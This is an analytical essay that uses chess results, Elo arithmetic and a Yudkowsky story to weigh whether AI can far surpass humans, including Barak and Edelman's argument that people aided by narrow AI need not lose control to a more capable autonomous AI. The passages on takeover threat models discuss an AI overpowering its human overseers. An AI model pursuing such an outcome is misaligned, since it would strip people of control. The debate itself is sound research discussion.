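The AI researcher François Chollet made a general version of the first inference in an online post, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", by which he means how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a ball that is nearly spherical can't get much rounder. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to the bound, and that they can get most of machines' advantages in speed and memory by using notebooks and computers.

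The post as quoted does not mention chess. Applied to chess, the argument would go like this:

1. Chess has a best possible standard of play.
2. The moves of the best human players are already close to that standard.
3. A stronger player can therefore improve on their moves only slightly.
4. Slightly better moves make only a slight difference to results.
5. So no machine can be far better than the best people.

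The conclusion is false as a claim about results. Even if the rating lists exaggerate Stockfish's lead by a factor of two, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score only about 7 points in a hundred games against it. At least one premise must therefore be wrong. Zermelo's theorem supports the premise that a best standard of play exists, and average losses of a few centipawns partly support the premise that top players are close to it. The weakest premise is that slightly better moves improve results only slightly.

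Chess ratings also differ from Chollet's ratio because they measure how well a player performs after learning, whereas the ratio depends on how little experience a learner needs. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading AI models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). That is at least 50,000 times as much. People could be far better learners than machines by Chollet's measure and still lose to them at chess.

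In three days, AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go far better than any person, as MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, points out in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It played many more games in that time than anyone could in a lifetime. An inefficient learner can still become the stronger player if it can practice fast enough.

As evidence for Chollet's side, Towell mentions people's scores of about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test this kind of learning. AI systems scored much lower at the time, but they have since reached human-level scores on the original version. The earlier human lead showed only that people were ahead of the machines of the day, and both could have been far from the bound.

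### The argument from room above people

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the dates for the second inference. It measures the human range from a beginner's rating of about 800 to Carlsen's 2882. A program written around 1957, apparently the first to play complete games, played at about 800. In 2006 the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above any human rating before or since. By July 2020 the top engine on that list was rated 3558. AI Impacts concludes that engines have had at least 14 years of progress beyond the human range, and says it knows of no particular upper bound.

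Some people argue that chess ability may extend far beyond the human level, because engines passed the best human players, kept improving for many years, and have no known limit. If that is true of chess, they expect it to be true of thinking in general.

Chess engine ratings show no slowdown at the top of the human range. Engines gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, but the 1957 rating is a rough guess, and faster computers contributed to the gains in both periods. The rating list compares engines with each other rather than with people, so 2006 is only an approximate date for when they passed the best human players. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts notes that winning one match did not make it the stronger player overall.

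Not knowing an upper bound on playing strength is not evidence that the limit is far away. Perfect play has a finite rating if games have a maximum length, and Regan estimates that this rating is no higher than about 4000. If he is right, the top engines may already be most of the way from the best human to perfect play. His estimates are too uncertain to rely on, but they are compatible with everything AI Impacts reports.

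The same figures can also be used to support the first side. Wikipedia, which AI Impacts cites, gives the average player a rating of 1500. Carlsen's peak rating is nearly 1,400 points above that and only 730 to 910 points below the Stockfish ratings given earlier. Taken at face value, the best human is much closer to the machine than to the average player. But either gap would make a match hopeless for the weaker player. By the Elo formula, the average player could expect about one draw in 1,400 games against Carlsen, and Carlsen about one in 95 against the higher-rated Stockfish.

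The same formula shows why progress beyond the human range can look unimportant. An engine rated 2902 would score 0.53 against a human rated 2882, and one rated 3558 would score 0.98. Another 234 points would take the engine to 3792 but raise its score by only about 0.015. The gain is small because the engine was already winning nearly every game.

### A player who cannot see anyone above him

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2025, makes fun of people who deny that anyone could be far above them. Its main character, Mr. Humman, belongs to a small-town chess club and believes he is in the "top tier" of players, where nobody is really better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman, Tessa, points out that this would require a rating of about 2330.

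Humman loses and blames luck. He did not realize he was losing until the master took his last rook. He admits that the master can play faster, but he cannot imagine how anyone's moves could be better than his, since he already knows about forks, skewers and pawn formations. He reasons the same way about intelligence, arguing that a species with language and abstract thought has reached the limit, so a superintelligent machine is impossible. Tessa replies that arguments like this would also prove that people are no smarter than squirrels.

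The story is right that a player's own impression is poor evidence of how close they are to the limit. Someone who could see exactly what a stronger player does better would already be close to playing that way. This applies to grandmasters as well as Humman. In the study that taught grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas, one of them failed all twelve puzzles before seeing the program's solutions.

But a perfect player would also find, correctly, that there was nothing left to learn. Showing that stronger play is possible takes results, which chess provides. Nobody has comparable results for a mind far more intelligent than people in every field. Tessa instead gives physical reasons to expect that such a mind is possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and its size depends on the width of a woman's hips, whereas a computer can be as large as a building. These facts are a good reason to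 doubt that human brains are at a physical limit, but they don't show how much a larger mind could achieve in a given field.

### How small edges decide games

Tessa also explains how one rating can describe players with different strengths and weaknesses. She imagines an arrow for every position, showing whose move would probably be better there and by how much. If 90 per cent of the arrows point towards the same player, that player will win most games, even though the other is better in some positions.

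A simple model shows that the stronger player needs far fewer than 90 per cent. Suppose that each player makes 40 moves, and that each pair of moves shifts the balance of the game by a random amount. The shifts favour the stronger player by a few centipawns on average, but they vary with a standard deviation of 25 centipawns. Over 40 turns the average edge grows 40-fold, while the random variation grows only by the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The chance that the stronger player is ahead at the end is therefore:

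chance of being ahead = Φ(average edge × √40 / 25)

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The next table compares a game in which any lead wins with one in which a lead of less than 150 centipawns is a draw. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Average edge per turn | Turns that favour the stronger player | Score if any lead wins | Rating gap | Score if small leads draw | Rating gap |
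|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 centipawn | 52% | 0.60 | 70 | 0.56 | 45 |
| 5 centipawns | 58% | 0.90 | 376 | 0.81 | 247 |
| 10 centipawns | 66% | 0.994 | 896 | 0.97 | 612 |

In the last row, the weaker player comes out ahead on about a third of all turns but almost never wins a game. Two players can therefore seem similar in quality when judged by single moves, yet have very different results.

The model underestimates how far a perfect player would lead a real grandmaster. Carlsen lost about 4 centipawns per move in his 2018 title match. With draws included, the model gives an opponent who lost nothing a lead of about 190 rating points over him. The engine lists suggest a lead several times as large. The most likely reason is that Carlsen's losses were measured in games against another human. A stronger opponent would set him harder problems, so his losses would be larger.

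apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, a reply to Yudkowsky's story, makes a related objection to Tessa's arrows. The arrows compare how well two players would do in the same position, but players also choose which positions they reach. If Humman has a favourite opening, it doesn't matter whether his rival could play it as well as he does. It matters only whether the rival can play well against it. A move's value also depends partly on the positions it leads to and on how well each player handles them, so no fixed score for each move can capture all of a player's skill.

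This criticism is fair if the arrows are taken as a full account of chess strength. But it does not help Humman's argument, because an opponent who steers the game well is even harder to beat than the quality of their individual moves suggests. apriiori accepts that ratings work and is confident that a machine could in principle trounce humanity.

### Why the lead is larger in Go and shogi

The programs DeepMind presented in 2017 led the best humans by more than 1,500 rating points in Go and shogi, but by less than 700 in chess. Someone who knew only the chess result might think people are much closer to the limit of what strategy games allow than someone who knew only the Go result would.

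Draws account for part of the difference. Go almost never ends in a draw, because under modern rules the second player's compensation includes half a point. Draws are also rare in shogi. In both games a small lead at the end wins, as in the middle columns of the table, whereas a weaker chess player can often be slightly worse throughout the game and still draw. With an edge of 10 centipawns, the possibility of a draw cuts the rating gap from 896 points to 612, although the players' skill is unchanged.

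The effect is much stronger when both players are very good. Suppose the average edge is only 1 centipawn per turn and the standard deviation has fallen to 5. If any lead is enough to win, the stronger player still wins 90 per cent of games. If a win requires a lead of 150 centipawns, the stronger player wins only about one game in 4,000 and draws nearly all the others. The two players would then have almost the same rating, even though one is clearly stronger.

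Longer games also give the stronger player more chances to benefit from the same small advantage. Go players often make more than 100 moves each. With an edge of 5 centipawns and no draws, the model gives a gap of 376 points over 40 turns and about 740 over 120.

Neither factor shows how close people are to perfect play in any of the three games. People may be closer to it in chess than in the other two, but draws make that hard to tell from the rating gap alone. The comparison does show that the size of a machine's lead depends heavily on the rules. If a small advantage at move 40 counted as a win in chess, Stockfish would have a larger lead over people without being any better at finding moves.

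The normal starting position also hides most of the difference between strong engines, so testers use openings that favour White. In other fields too, equal results may only mean that the contest is too easy for the competitors.

### Unequal starts and human allies

An engine that beats everyone from a level start does not win from every position. No amount of skill lets a player with only a king give checkmate. In odds games, Leela can beat grandmasters at blitz when it starts without a rook, but masters can hold their own against it at the same odds in slow games. The value of greater skill depends on the material, the time and the opponent.

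Real conflicts, unlike chess games, rarely begin with equal forces. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, use this difference to challenge the idea that people would inevitably lose control to a more capable AI. They say the best human has no serious chance at chess against software on an ordinary laptop. But in most other contests, people can use every tool they have, including AI systems. They therefore think the relevant comparison is between an AI that makes its own long-term plans and people helped by AI systems with narrower, short-term tasks. They imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

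Finalists in correspondence chess use engines and now draw almost every game, so a person with a strong engine can hold out against any opponent who has a similar one. It is less clear whether the person contributes anything. Teams of people and engines still played better than engines alone in 2007 and 2008, but by 2013 engines had closed most of the gap.

Yudkowsky's story gives a reason for this. After losing, Humman offers to become the International Master's partner, arguing that two heads are better than one. Tessa explains that the master could answer any question about a position faster than he could describe it to Humman, and would then have to check Humman's answer anyway. The same can happen when people work with much stronger machines. A person who can't tell good advice from bad either accepts the machine's choice or makes it worse.

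People can rely on a chess engine to try to win for them. Barak and Edelman's argument assumes that people can rely on short-term AI systems in the same way. They expect this because such systems have no long-term goals and produce work that people can evaluate on its own, such as software or a bridge design. The correspondence results support the idea that access to similar tools can make up for a large difference in ability. The results do not show whether the tools will stay reliable or whether one side will have much better ones.

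### Winning without understanding every position

Stockfish can misjudge fortresses that a beginner understands. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses this to argue that a machine can dominate people without understanding every position better than they do. If so, people may be unable to beat an AI system even if it is worse than a child at a few tasks.

One reply is that the weakness reflects the developers' priorities more than the nature of machines, since fixing it would gain few points in test games. On this view, Stockfish's developers could have fixed its blind spots earlier, and future AI systems need not have similar ones.

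People might instead try to exploit Stockfish's blind spots, but knowing that they exist isn't enough. A player has to steer Stockfish into a fortress from a normal opening, and Stockfish will usually be winning long before then. Tessa makes the same point about the visiting master. Other masters might find his weaknesses, but that doesn't mean Humman can detect or exploit them.

apriiori expects that people could eventually construct a winning line against any current engine that always repeats its moves, though with great difficulty. Even so, it would work only against that version with the same settings.

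Outside chess, uneven abilities may matter more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against treating intelligence as a single scale on which AI overtakes people. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. In chess, a weakness matters only if the game reaches a position that exposes it, and Stockfish has a lot of control over which positions arise. A machine acting in the world would have less control over which problems it faced, so its weak areas would be harder to avoid. How much this would help people depends on whether the machine needs abilities in those areas to succeed.

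### Fields where more skill helps less

Barak and Edelman think chess is a poor guide to long-term planning because the world is much less predictable than a chessboard. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but they expect diminishing returns in setting long-term strategy, where results depend on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

They argue that predicting events further ahead takes more skill, but the events also become inherently more uncertain. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until, beyond some point, even the best forecaster can do no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb. An engine can justify a queen sacrifice with a huge tree of moves and replies, because the rules fix what can happen next. A company's plan built the same way would fail as soon as a competitor or customer did something not in the tree.

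They support this with Swedish data from tests that men took on entering the army. The figures show how far the average score in each occupation lay above the general average, in standard deviations:

| Occupation | Test score above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
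| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |

Leaders of the largest companies scored lower than doctors but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that leadership depends less on this kind of ability. But chief executives' scores rise with company size, which suggests that the ability still helps, or at least that larger companies select for it. Pay also reflects responsibility and bargaining power. All of these people are within the human range, so the data cannot show what a mind far outside it could do.

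MIRI uses coin flips for a different purpose, but they show clearly how chance can limit skill. Suppose that a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. A simple rule called Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads from past flips:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about 67 per cent. If a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule's estimate will be close to that figure after a couple of hundred flips. Someone who knew the bias from the start would then have almost no advantage, and no intelligence could predict single flips correctly more than 73 per cent of the time on average. If the coin is fair, nobody can do better than 50 per cent. These limits come from the coin's randomness, and a predictor needs very little skill to reach them.

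Chess has a fixed limit, but players need enormous skill to get close to it. Arithmetic is a simpler example of a field with a limit. A cleverer machine cannot improve on a correct answer, though it may find it faster. Barak and Edelman note that people once worked as "computers", doing calculations for NASA until the 1960s, and that a ten-dollar calculator can now outperform everyone on earth. Machines can therefore make human work in a field obsolete even when performance has a hard limit.

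For open-ended problems, nobody knows whether there is a ceiling or where it would be. Towell's example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on interactions among thousands of parts, and Towell argues that people can't consider enough of these interactions at once, even with notebooks and databases. They worked on the problem for decades before DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes. If Towell is right, external memory doesn't make up for all of a machine's advantages, though Chollet suggests it makes up for most of them. But people built AlphaFold, so the example equally shows how much they can do with the right tool.

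MIRI argues that someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. Chess has no real equivalent. A grandmaster may not understand why Stockfish's move is good, but it is always one of the 20 to 40 legal moves the grandmaster could have considered. Where people don't yet know the rules, a stronger mind might find options they didn't know existed, so chess may understate what such a mind could do. Chess may also overstate how much careful planning helps in a chaotic world.

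### Whether one skill can stand for many

The two sides also disagree about whether being better in general means anything. In the 2017 essay that MIRI was answering, Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that it doesn't. Under this theorem, no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Towell later used the same theorem against Chollet, arguing that people could be near the optimum only for the kinds of problems their ancestors faced.

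MIRI's answer rebuts both uses of the theorem. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and we do not live in such a world. Laplace's rule does well with a coin of any bias and loses very little if the coin is fair. A person can also spot patterns that the rule misses, such as strict alternation between heads and tails. Some methods are therefore more general than others for the problems that actually come up. In Yudkowsky's story, Humman cites the theorem to show that nobody can be better than him at chess, and Tessa replies that it would also imply he is no better than a five-year-old.

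Stockfish shows that a machine can far exceed people in one field without any broader intelligence, so chess cannot settle how far this generality goes. AlphaZero's method was somewhat more general, since it also mastered Go and shogi, but in all three games the program knew the exact rules, could play itself as often as needed, and always got a clear result. Barak and Edelman expect AI to advance fastest on tasks that developers can evaluate in a similar way, and more slowly on plans that take years to test. MIRI sees no sharp boundary between these kinds of task, and points out that human civilization also taught itself, through what MIRI calls a kind of self-play, with no older civilization to learn from. But that took thousands of years, and a machine that had to learn from the real world could not speed up most of its experiments the way AlphaZero sped up its games.
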